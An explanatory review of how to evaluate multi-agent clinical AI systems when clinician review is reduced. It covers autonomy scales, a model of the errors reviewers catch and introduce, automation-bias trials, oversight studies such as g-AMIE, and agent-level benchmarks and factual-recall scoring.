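# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems in clinical workflows when human oversight is reduced

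## Multi-agent AI in clinical work and what reduced oversight means

A multi-agent clinical system is software in which two or more AI agents divide clinical work and pass results to one another. Researchers have built such systems to work up diagnoses, write reports, code records for billing and match patients to appointments. In most of them, a clinician still approves the output before anything happens to a patient. Removing that approval changes what an evaluation has to show, because an error the clinician would have caught now takes effect.

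### From a language model to a team of agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a prompt. When a doctor asks one about abdominal pain, it only returns an answer. An agent is an LLM with a role, instructions and often tools, and it takes steps towards a goal. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and revising the next step. In many systems, the model writes a structured request, such as one for a blood result, and the surrounding software, which Ahn calls the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The harness also sets permissions and keeps the logs. Two hospitals can therefore run the same model and have different agents, one able to read laboratory results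 and the other able to order tests.

Authors disagree about how much of this a system needs before the term applies. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts any one of four features: several steps in which earlier outputs shape later ones, a choice of tools during the task, a memory of the task, or coordination among roles. Ahn requires the whole loop, including feedback. Three prompts chained in a fixed order would meet Xu and colleagues' definition but probably not Ahn's. The wider definition is more useful for safety work because a mistake can pass through a fixed chain just as easily.

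A hypothetical 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain that started three hours ago. He has atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder in which clots can form in the heart, and he stopped his blood thinner two weeks ago. His belly is soft, which doesn't fit with such severe pain. An experienced doctor would worry that a clot has lodged in an artery supplying the bowel (acute mesenteric ischaemia) and want an urgent CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries. Without knowing that he had stopped his blood thinner, a doctor could mistake his condition for a stomach bug.

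Three agents handle his case. The information-gathering agent asks him questions on a tablet and searches his record. The interpreting agent turns blood results and scan reports into findings, such as a raised lactate, which can mean that tissue is short of oxygen. The diagnosing agent uses the history and findings to rank the possible causes and propose next steps. An orchestrator, which can be another agent or an ordinary program, assigns these tasks and routes the outputs. A handoff is any transfer of information or responsibility, whether between agents or from the diagnosing agent to the doctor on duty. The agents and the software that connects them make up the multi-agent system.

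Xu and colleagues call this layout hierarchical. A hospital could instead have several diagnosing agents of equal rank debate the case and vote, or have all the agents read and write one shared case file instead of sending messages. A central orchestrator is a single point of failure, and its errors affect everything downstream, while agents of equal rank need a rule for settling disagreements. Ahn also lists problems that a single agent does not have, including hidden intermediate messages, inconsistent shared states and confusion over authority. For example, if the diagnosing agent works from a copy of the case file that predates the man's answer about his blood thinner, the system can send him home even though each agent did its own job properly.

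### Where oversight becomes reduced oversight

Case-specific review means that a clinician checks and approves the system's output for an individual patient before it takes effect. Reduced oversight means that some actions take effect without that review.

AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, classifies arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts with no human review. On-the-loop supervision already counts as reduced oversight. A doctor watching a screen of forty patients can interrupt an order for the man with abdominal pain, but if she is busy with someone else, the order goes through without her approval.

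Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a finer scale, which they published as a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Their "clinical autonomy gradient" has five levels. Applied to this patient, the levels would run roughly as follows:

- A0, informational support: the system displays general information on the causes of acute abdominal pain.
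- A1, advisory decision support: the system recommends a CT angiogram for this man, and the doctor writes the order if she agrees.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the system prepares the order, ready to send, and the doctor releases it.
- A3, bounded delegated action: the system sends the order itself, within limits that the hospital set beforehand.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the system goes on managing his care over hours or days and adjusts its own course as his condition changes.

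Two of the steps between levels matter most. Liu and Liu call one of them, the step from A1 to A2, the action-enablement boundary. At A1 the doctor has to turn advice into an order, while at A2 an executable order already exists and needs only her release to take effect. They require this authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, a standard that a doctor clearing twenty prepared orders with one click would hardly meet.

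Reduced oversight begins at the step from A2 to A3, the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the system may act without anyone authorizing the action for the particular patient. The head of the emergency department may have agreed last month to a rule that covers similar patients, but nobody has agreed to this patient's scan. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same line between drafting an order set for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously, and adds that human oversight is most meaningful before actions with grave or irreversible consequences. By that reasoning, a repeat blood test is a much easier candidate for A3 than an operation.

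### Why a product has no single level

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task-action pair within the workflow where it runs, rather than to the product as a whole. The level depends only on who holds the authority to execute and whether a human authorizes the particular case. They further describe the set-up by how strongly the system influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and whether its scope can change.

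Working in pairs is useful in the emergency department, for example, where the same three agents might reorder a blood test without asking (A3), prepare the CT angiogram for the doctor's release (A2) and only suggest a call to the surgeon (A1). A single autonomy label for all three actions would be misleading. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, similarly warns that a single label can hide important differences in decision support, execution and human oversight. In kidney medicine, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends thresholds for which actions may run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which must go to a human.

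The level of autonomy can even change from patient to patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for tools that act autonomously on some cases and only support the clinician on others. An evaluator then also has to test the rule that sorts the cases. If a system discharges only the abdominal-pain patients it rates as low risk, its safety depends on the accuracy of those ratings, and it might well rate the man whose blood thinner went unrecorded as low risk.

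The gradient is still a proposal. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and invented scenarios, and they state that this does not establish reliability or the safety of delegated action. They also want independent tests of whether different assessors would put the same pair at the same level. They do not think every hospital should move up the levels, and A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Their proposed "autonomy safety case" would tie any grant of authority to evidence from the deployment itself.

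### The same label on different scales

Other authors use almost the same labels for different things. Xu and colleagues run from A0 to A3: suggest-only, draft-for-sign-off, execute-with-gates and autonomous execution. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, run from L0 to L3. Their L0 informs, L1 extracts and summarizes, L2 recommends, and L3 plans and prepares actions under explicit human review. An order for a routine blood test would land in roughly these places:

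| What happens to the order | Liu and Liu | Xu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system recommends the test and the doctor writes the order | A1 | A0 | L2 |
| The system drafts the order and the doctor signs it | A2 | A1 | L3 |
| The system places the order after an automatic rule check | A3 | A2 | no level |
| The system completes several steps without approval | A3 or A4 | A3 | no level |

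A2 is the label most likely to cause problems, because the two schemes define it differently. In Liu and Liu's gradient, a clinician has approved every A2 action. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, A2 actions pass through gates such as policy checks, and only sensitive or high-risk ones need explicit human authorization. A hospital operating at A2 under Xu and colleagues' scheme could therefore issue orders that no clinician has seen.

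"Level 3" is also ambiguous. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the move from advisory support to delegated execution at Level 3, whereas at Ye and colleagues' L3 the system still queues a drafted order for sign-off. To interpret a claim that a product "performs safely at level 3", a reader needs to know which scale the developer used and who approved each case during the test. Liu and Liu's labels are the most useful for evaluating reduced oversight because they change at the point where human approval is no longer required.

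### Three levels of measurement

Autonomy levels describe what a system is allowed to do, not how well it does it. An evaluator can measure its performance at three places.

An agent-level measure scores one agent on its own task with its inputs held fixed. The evaluator might give the interpreting agent the same correct blood results for the man many times and count how often it reports the raised lactate.

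An interaction-level measure scores what happens between agents. To test for lost information, the evaluator would record in the information-gathering agent's notes that the blood thinner was stopped, then check whether this reaches the diagnosing agent intact. The evaluator would also look for lost dissent, as when the interpreting agent marks a finding as doubtful but the final summary omits the doubt.

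A system-level measure assesses how the whole workflow affects the patient. For this man, the obvious measures are whether he gets the scan and how many minutes he waits for it. A system that scanned everybody would never miss him, so the evaluator also has to count the patients with harmless pain whom the system sends for unnecessary scans.

A good score at one of these places does not guarantee a good score at another. Xu and colleagues note that improving a component can degrade the performance of the whole system. For example, a new version of the information-gathering agent might score better because it takes a more complete history, but list the blood thinner on the fourth page, where it is easy to miss. A system can also perform well despite a failed handoff. The diagnosing agent may order the right scan because of the lactate alone, without ever having been told about the blood thinner.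 The result is excellent for this patient, but the same failed handoff could lead the agent to miss the scan for a patient whose lactate has not yet risen.

### What existing evaluations leave out

Little of the published evidence comes from systems used in patient care. In a short narrative review of clinical AI agents from November, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. They count 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 in simulated settings, 30 on past clinical data, 6 pilot deployments and 6 prospective studies, which add up to 183 although their survey covers 223. Only the 12 pilot and prospective studies took place in live clinical work, and Xu and colleagues define the pilots as running under close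 human supervision.

Benchmarks, the largest group, generally compare an output with an answer fixed in advance. A system that names mesenteric ischaemia gets the point whether it took the blood thinner into account or guessed, and whether it requested one test or nine. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs. Ahn agrees that assessing the final output is not enough and would add, among other things, the choice of tools, harmful omissions, how readily the system abstains and the workload it leaves for humans.

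The other gap is that many designs assume a clinician will be involved. Ye and colleagues build review into their highest level. Xu and colleagues found no fully autonomous deployment among the systems they reviewed, and high-risk or irreversible actions consistently required human approval. Their literature search ended in October 2025, so it could not have included the experiment in Utah, where an agent has been renewing some prescriptions by itself since January 2026, according to the blog post *Les agents IA arrivent en médecine. Que faut-il en attendre ?* (2026). *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy.

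In one of the better studies, reviewed by Ahn, Ferber and colleagues tested an oncology agent on 20 fictional cases and found that 6 of 245 response units were potentially harmful. At A1, these are bad suggestions that an oncologist may notice, but at A3 some of them could become treatment. The rate is the same in both settings. By itself, it can't show how many harmful responses would reach a patient, because it doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches them.

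Ardic describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not an intrinsic capability of the agent. A hospital can therefore remove it without changing the software or its benchmark scores, even though doing so changes the system that treats the patient. In October 2026 the American Medical Association said in a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence", according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. For the man with abdominal pain, the relevant evidence would have to come from the version of the system in which no doctor looks at the order before it goes out.

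## What clinician review contributes and how to estimate its loss

To estimate how many harmful outputs a clinician would stop, such as those from Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent, an evaluator can treat the clinician as a component of the system, with its own success and error rates, and ask what changes when the hospital removes it.

### The arithmetic of removing review

A simple model needs only three rates:

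- e, the AI's error rate: the share of cases in which its output would harm the patient if it took effect.
- c, the catch rate: the share of those harmful outputs that the clinician detects and stops.
- r, the reviewer-introduced error rate: the share of correct outputs that she turns into harmful ones, for example by cancelling a scan that the patient needed.

When a clinician reviews the AI's outputs, a patient can be harmed if the clinician misses an error or changes a correct output to a wrong one. Without review, every AI error takes effect.

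Harm with review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Harm without review = e

The difference between the two is e·c − (1 − e)·r, where e·c is the errors the clinician stops and (1 − e)·r is the errors she adds. Removing her therefore increases harm only when she stops more errors than she adds.

Suppose that e is 2%, c is 60% and r is 0.3%. In 10,000 cases the AI makes 200 harmful errors. Clinicians stop 120 of them, miss 80 and introduce about 29 new errors among the 9,800 correct outputs. About 109 patients come to harm with review (1.1%) and 200 without it (2%). These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on c:

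| Catch rate | AI errors missed | Errors reviewers add | Patients harmed with review | Change if review stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20 | 29 | 49 | +151 |
| 60% | 80 | 29 | 109 | +91 |
| 30% | 140 | 29 | 169 | +31 |
| 15% | 170 | 29 | 199 | +1 |
| 10% | 180 | 29 | 209 | −9 |

The break-even point is a catch rate of just under 15%. Below that, the clinicians in this example cause more harm than they prevent. The same reviewer also becomes less useful as the AI's error rate falls. If c stays at 60% and r at 0.3%, review stops reducing harm once e falls to about 0.5%, because the few errors clinicians catch are offset by the correct outputs they spoil.

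The model treats all harms as equally serious, which they rarely are. For the 68-year-old man with abdominal pain, a missed clot could be fatal, while an unnecessary scan would expose him to some radiation and take an hour. If the errors that clinicians catch are on average ten times as serious as the ones they introduce, the break-even catch rate drops to about 1.5%. The model also leaves out the clinician's time and any delay while a case waits for review.

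A single value of c also hides differences between kinds of error. A doctor would probably notice a tenfold overdose. She is much less likely to notice that a handoff left out the fact that the man's blood thinner had been stopped, because the summary she reads makes sense without it. In a multi-agent system the reviewer often sees only the last output in the chain, so an evaluator should estimate c separately for errors visible in that output and errors that began earlier in the chain.

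### What override logs can show

The easiest evidence to get about c is the override log, the software's record of whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected each output. It is usually summarized as an agreement rate, which is a poor guide to correctness. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of outputs, and one who approved everything unread would accept 100%. Any rate in between could come from reviewers with very different catch rates. The same caution applies to the physician agreement rates from Utah's experiment with prescription renewals.

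Overrides also mix corrections of harmful errors with changes of wording. If 2% of outputs contain harmful errors, and clinicians stop 60% of those but also reword 5% of the correct outputs, the log will show changes in about 6.1% of cases, of which only 1.2 percentage points are real catches. Someone has to review the changes to tell the two apart. Even then, the log omits errors that nobody noticed, so it can provide the number of errors caught but not the total number of errors, and calculating c requires both.

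The most informative log comes from clinics where AI checks clinicians' work, rather than the reverse. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It runs in the background during a visit and returns green, yellow or red. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but may leave everything unchanged. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red.

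They also ran the tool in shadow mode for clinicians without access to it, logging the alerts without showing them to anyone. This gave them a comparison group, which an ordinary override log lacks. After the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts had only a slightly lower left-in-red rate than colleagues who didn't. The managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were often not acting on good advice. Coaching and individual feedback then brought the rate down substantially. Without the shadow group, they might have credited the tool with every alert that turned from red to green.

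The episode also shows that to catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the warning sign, recognize it and act on it. The catch rate c is the product of the rates for these three steps, and the left-in-red rate mostly measures the last. The left-in-red rate also uses the AI's colour as the standard, and a clinician can clear some red alerts either by filling in a missing vital sign or by changing a wrong prescription.

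Korom and colleagues had better evidence than the log for the tool's effect on care. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics, and the analysis compared 57 who had the tool, AI Consult, with 49 who didn't. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, whose model ran the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

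A second look can evidently reduce errors in live care, at least as far as physicians can judge from visit records. The study can't provide a value of c for a doctor who checks an AI, because in the study the AI checked the clinicians. But its design would transfer well: random assignment by clinician, logging in both groups, and raters who don't know which clinicians had the AI.

### Planted errors and automation bias

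An evaluator who plants errors knows the total number, which is otherwise unknown. Most studies that use planted errors are about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticizing AI output. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

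Blinded graders gave physicians with clean recommendations an average score of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors in the three cases that had them. If the physicians did as well as the control group on their clean cases, they must have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. That is a rough estimate of the catch rate, and probably too high, because some physicians never looked at the recommendation. The result suggests that training does not solve the problem. But following every recommendation blindly would have produced a wrong diagnosis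 in at least half of all cases, and the physicians were wrong in about a quarter. The trial demonstrates automation bias, but it is also decent evidence that reviewers stop a good many errors.

Other experiments give very different figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the catch rates in the example above were 19.8% and 45.5%, review would leave about 190 patients harmed with the inexperienced readers and 138 with the very experienced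 ones, compared with 200 without review.

At the other end, *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate implies that clinicians caught about 75% of the wrong diagnoses.

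The range of 20% to 75% is too wide for a hospital to take a value from it. Part of the spread comes from differences between reviewers and between tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI outputs, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

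The review interface also affects how well clinicians judge AI recommendations. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lower end of that interval is a small effect, and the traffic light can help only when the other models recognize the error. Still, a hospital can evidently change c by redesigning the review, so a value measured with one interface may not hold for another.

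Planted errors introduce their own biases. They may be easier to spot than real ones, because researchers choose clinically significant, clear mistakes, while a real error may be a plausible omission. Reviewers may also be more alert when half of the cases contain errors than when one in fifty does. Both effects would make c look too high. The opening run of correct suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study has the opposite effect, although it may better reflect working with a system that is usually right. A fairer test would copy errors the system has actually made, mix them into the normal queue at a low rate, and intercept any planted order before it reaches a patient.

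Sample size also limits how precisely the hospital can estimate the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. To find 50 natural errors at an error rate of 2%, the hospital would have to examine about 2,500 cases closely.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign that physicians were copying the AI. It compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81). The researchers take this as compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. The result does count against wholesale copying, but the notes would look just as similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison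 doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

### Comparing cases before and after review

Blinded second review is slower than the other two methods, but it is the only one that can estimate e, c and r together. A second clinician assesses a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Graders then compare this assessment with the AI's draft and with the version the first reviewer approved. They record a catch when the first reviewer corrected a wrong draft, and count towards r any correct draft that the reviewer made wrong.

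Hiding the AI's answer matters because reviewers ordinarily see it before they assess the case. A doctor who reads "gastroenteritis, low risk" before she reads the history is no longer forming an independent opinion. An evaluator can measure how much this weakens review by randomly assigning some reviewers to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the before-and-after comparison to a multi-agent system, g-AMIE. The system comes from Google's work on AMIE, an AI that interviews patients by text. One agent takes the history, a second checks each reply so that the patient doesn't get individual medical advice, and a third writes the clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the case, edits the documents and decides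 whether to release the message. This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because nothing reaches the patient without the physician's approval.

The study used 60 invented scenarios with patient actors, and 20 experienced primary care physicians served as overseers. Independent physicians rated the documents before and after the overseers' edits. The overseers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. Yet their edits improved the rated quality of the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). The independent physicians also judged that in 43.3% of cases the overseer had not edited the patient message appropriately. The edits produced no statistically significant improvement across the quality ratings.

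The raters scored quality rather than harm, and a correction that prevents an injury may not change a diagnosis score at all, so the scores don't establish that r was larger than e·c or that the system would do better alone. In one scenario g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected such confabulations, meaning details that the AI got wrong or made up. Edits also improved the follow-up plans but generally made the choice of investigations worse. The overseers had no training for the task and couldn't contact the patient, and some edited with billing in mind, which the raters may not have valued.

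The same overseers reviewed drafts by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians, and those drafts tended to improve. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could be regression towards the mean, since a strong draft has more room to get worse. If so, r isn't a fixed trait of the reviewer and may rise as the AI's drafts get better. Besides accepting bad advice, physicians can evidently fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

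Of the three rates, r is the hardest to estimate. At 0.3%, a thousand correct outputs would contain about three reviewer-introduced errors, so 60 scenarios are far too few to measure it. The second reviewer is fallible too. When three raters labelled the turns of g-AMIE's predecessor for medical advice, they agreed on only 80% of them. And if the AI never recorded that the man had stopped his blood thinner, a second doctor who reads the same notes will miss it as well, so she needs to see the original conversation or, better still, talk to the patient.

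The patient's eventual outcome is a firmer standard than another opinion. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 real patients who chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. The final diagnosis, taken from the chart eight weeks after the visit, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases. This standard isn't fully independent of AMIE, because the treating clinicians received the list before they saw the patients and could have been influenced by it.

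A physician watched every chat live and was told to step in if there was a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, potential for clinical harm in the conversation, or a request to stop. None of the 100 chats needed stopping. This is reassuring about AMIE's conduct, although zero in 100 is still compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The result is no evidence about c, because the count of stops excludes both the errors that supervisors corrected with the patient afterwards and any they overlooked. The study also had no group without a supervisor, the patients had already been screened for emergencies, and AMIE's management plans never reached them.

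### Safeguard or formality

In *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, a commentary with no new data, Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) argue strongly for clinician review. They say fluent text makes omissions harder to see, so checking it takes real work, which they call a "verification tax". Under their proposal for primary care, no AI message would go to a patient without documented human review, and no AI could place an order. Advanced practice nurses would do the first check of messages and routine documents, in protected time.

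A better argument than the one defenders of review give is that review limits the harm when the AI's error rate, e, is higher than estimated. Suppose that a software update raises e from 2% to 6% and nobody notices. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, about 159 more patients in every 10,000 come to harm. Without reviewers, 400 more do.

The opposing view is that routine sign-off is often a formality. A doctor who clears twenty prepared orders with one click may catch almost none of the errors, so the hospital would lose very little by removing her sign-off and would get her time back. That time is considerable, since overseeing g-AMIE took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. The mammography experiment and the g-AMIE edits are the best evidence for this view.

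It is probably right about some sign-offs, but it doesn't establish that withdrawing them is safe. At a catch rate of 10%, the example gives 209 harmed patients with review and 200 without. If the hospital's limit is 100, both arrangements exceed it. A low catch rate is also a reason to improve the review, and the trial with accuracy cues suggests that this is possible. Since measured catch rates vary so much, it is sensible to assume that review matters until the hospital has measured c for the particular task, with its own staff and screens. Liu and Liu likewise want controls to ensure that human review is effective.

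Both sides tend to overlook the effect on the clinician. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected to hand over tasks but keep the responsibility. "In the end it's still me who is responsible", said one physician, even if the system had made the decision. Others feared that constant monitoring would replace their paperwork, and a nurse worried that people would "stop questioning the system because it usually works". If the nurse is right, the catch rate c falls as the error rate e falls, and a catch rate measured in the first month will be too high by the end of the year.

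Most of these are expectations about systems the interviewees had not yet used, but they point to a problem with reduced oversight. When a system acts at A3, the doctor loses the chance to catch an error but may still have to answer for it. Even at A2, her name on an order shows who is accountable but gives little evidence of whether she could have changed anything. An evaluator should therefore record how long she had the case open, whether she could see the original information, and whether she had the authority to stop the action.

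## What to measure in each agent

A hospital that withdraws clinician review has to find out which agent makes the errors. An agent-level test gives one agent fixed inputs, so no other agent can have caused a wrong answer.

### Accuracy on fixed inputs

Task accuracy is the share of cases an agent gets right when its inputs are correct and complete. To measure the interpreting agent's accuracy, an evaluator could collect blood results from 500 past patients, have two doctors agree on the findings in each, and count how often the agent reports the same findings. For the 68-year-old man with abdominal pain, the agent has to report the raised lactate.

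A single pass or fail per case doesn't show where an agent went wrong, so some benchmarks also score individual steps. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. A single agent searched a patient's record, placed orders and wrote the note, and the benchmark checked 670 milestones across the tasks. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

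On average, half of the failed milestones concerned clinical reasoning, which the researchers call the main bottleneck. But that share depends on how many milestones test reasoning, as well as how often agents fail them. If half of all milestones test reasoning, half of the failures would involve reasoning even if the agents were equally bad at everything.

The closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is more useful for reduced oversight. Both models left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety caveat more often than they reached a wrong conclusion, which was uncommon. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in the note but never placed it. A doctor who signs the orders herself might notice that the man's CT angiogram is missing. At A3, where the system acts without her approval, he would keep waiting for the scan while the note looked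 fine.

Fixed inputs also make the task easier than it is in practice. The *AgentClinic* benchmark requires the model to question a simulated patient and request tests. Diagnostic accuracy in this format could drop to below a tenth of the accuracy on the same problems presented as complete written questions.

### Choosing and using tools

An evaluator can measure how often an agent calls the right tool when the task needs one, and how often it enters the right values (parameters). Before the CT angiogram, the diagnosing agent might use a calculator to estimate the man's kidney function, because the contrast dye can harm the kidneys. If it picks the right calculator but enters his weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the estimate will be wrong.

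Good tools can make agents much more accurate. Ahn describes a study by Goodell and colleagues in which task-specific calculators cut the error rate on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based ones. Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent used its tools correctly in 56 of the 64 calls that its cases required (87.5%). That figure excludes unnecessary calls, so an agent that ordered every available scan could still score 100%. The evaluator has to count unnecessary calls too.

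A tool call can also run without technical errors and still be clinically wrong. Microsoft's documentation for agent evaluators describes one check for whether a tool call succeeded and another for whether the agent understood and used the result. If an agent ordered a head scan for the man with abdominal pain, the order would pass the first check.

Test environments can hide failed orders too. MedAgentBench, another benchmark built on a record system, tells the agent that any readable order succeeded, without placing it. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent an identical order to two addresses on the benchmark's record server. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other, but an agent in the benchmark would have received the same confirmation for both. Checking the record for the order afterwards, as PhysicianBench does,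 is safer.

### Facts included, omitted and distorted

Summaries are harder to score than orders because two good summaries can use different words. Measures that count shared words don't help much, since "takes a blood thinner" and "stopped his blood thinner" share most of their words but differ in meaning. Microsoft's TBFact instead compares individual factual claims. It is part of an evaluation framework for Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, a multi-agent system that prepares cases for molecular tumor boards, meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment.

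*Towards Robust Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems in Clinical Settings* (Qiu, Schettini and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that scores individual agents on TBFact and on the relevance of the information they retrieve. It scores the orchestrator on how well it chooses agents and tools, handles the user's request, and combines the outputs of several agents. GPT-4o judged the orchestrator on simulated conversations and gave it average scores, out of 5, of 4 for choosing agents, 4.5 for handling requests and 3.7 for combining outputs. These results are preliminary, and the developers mostly used the judge's explanations to guide their work.

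Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, set out TBFact in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the agent's summary and a reference summary into short claims that someone could verify.
2. It rates each claim as high, medium or low in importance.
3. It judges whether the other summary supports each claim fully, partially or not at all, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Recall is the score for the reference's claims, and precision is the score for the agent's.
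4. It sorts the mismatches into omissions and unsupported claims.

Suppose that the information-gathering agent summarizes the man's history, and a doctor's summary serves as the reference:

| Claim in the doctor's summary | What the agent wrote | Judgement | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe abdominal pain for three hours | Severe abdominal pain | Partial | 0.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation | Full | 1 |
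| Stopped his blood thinner two weeks ago | Takes a blood thinner | None | 0 |
| Soft belly | Soft belly | Full | 1 |

Recall is 2.5 out of 4, or 63%. The agent would get the same score if it had left out the blood thinner, but the false statement is more dangerous because it makes a clot seem less likely. Evaluators should therefore report distortions separately from omissions. If the agent adds that the man used to smoke, which is true but not in the doctor's summary, its precision falls just as it would for an invented fact.

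Blondeel and colleagues tested the Patient History agent alone, on the records of 71 cancer patients. Its recall for high-importance facts was 0.84 with each partial match counted as half, while the often-quoted figure of up to 94% counts partial matches in full. Together, the two figures imply that the agent captured about 74% of these facts fully and 20% partially, and missed 6%. A partial match may lack the part that matters. A more specific prompt had raised recall from 0.66 to 0.84, partly by naming the kinds of facts that the reference summaries tended to contain.

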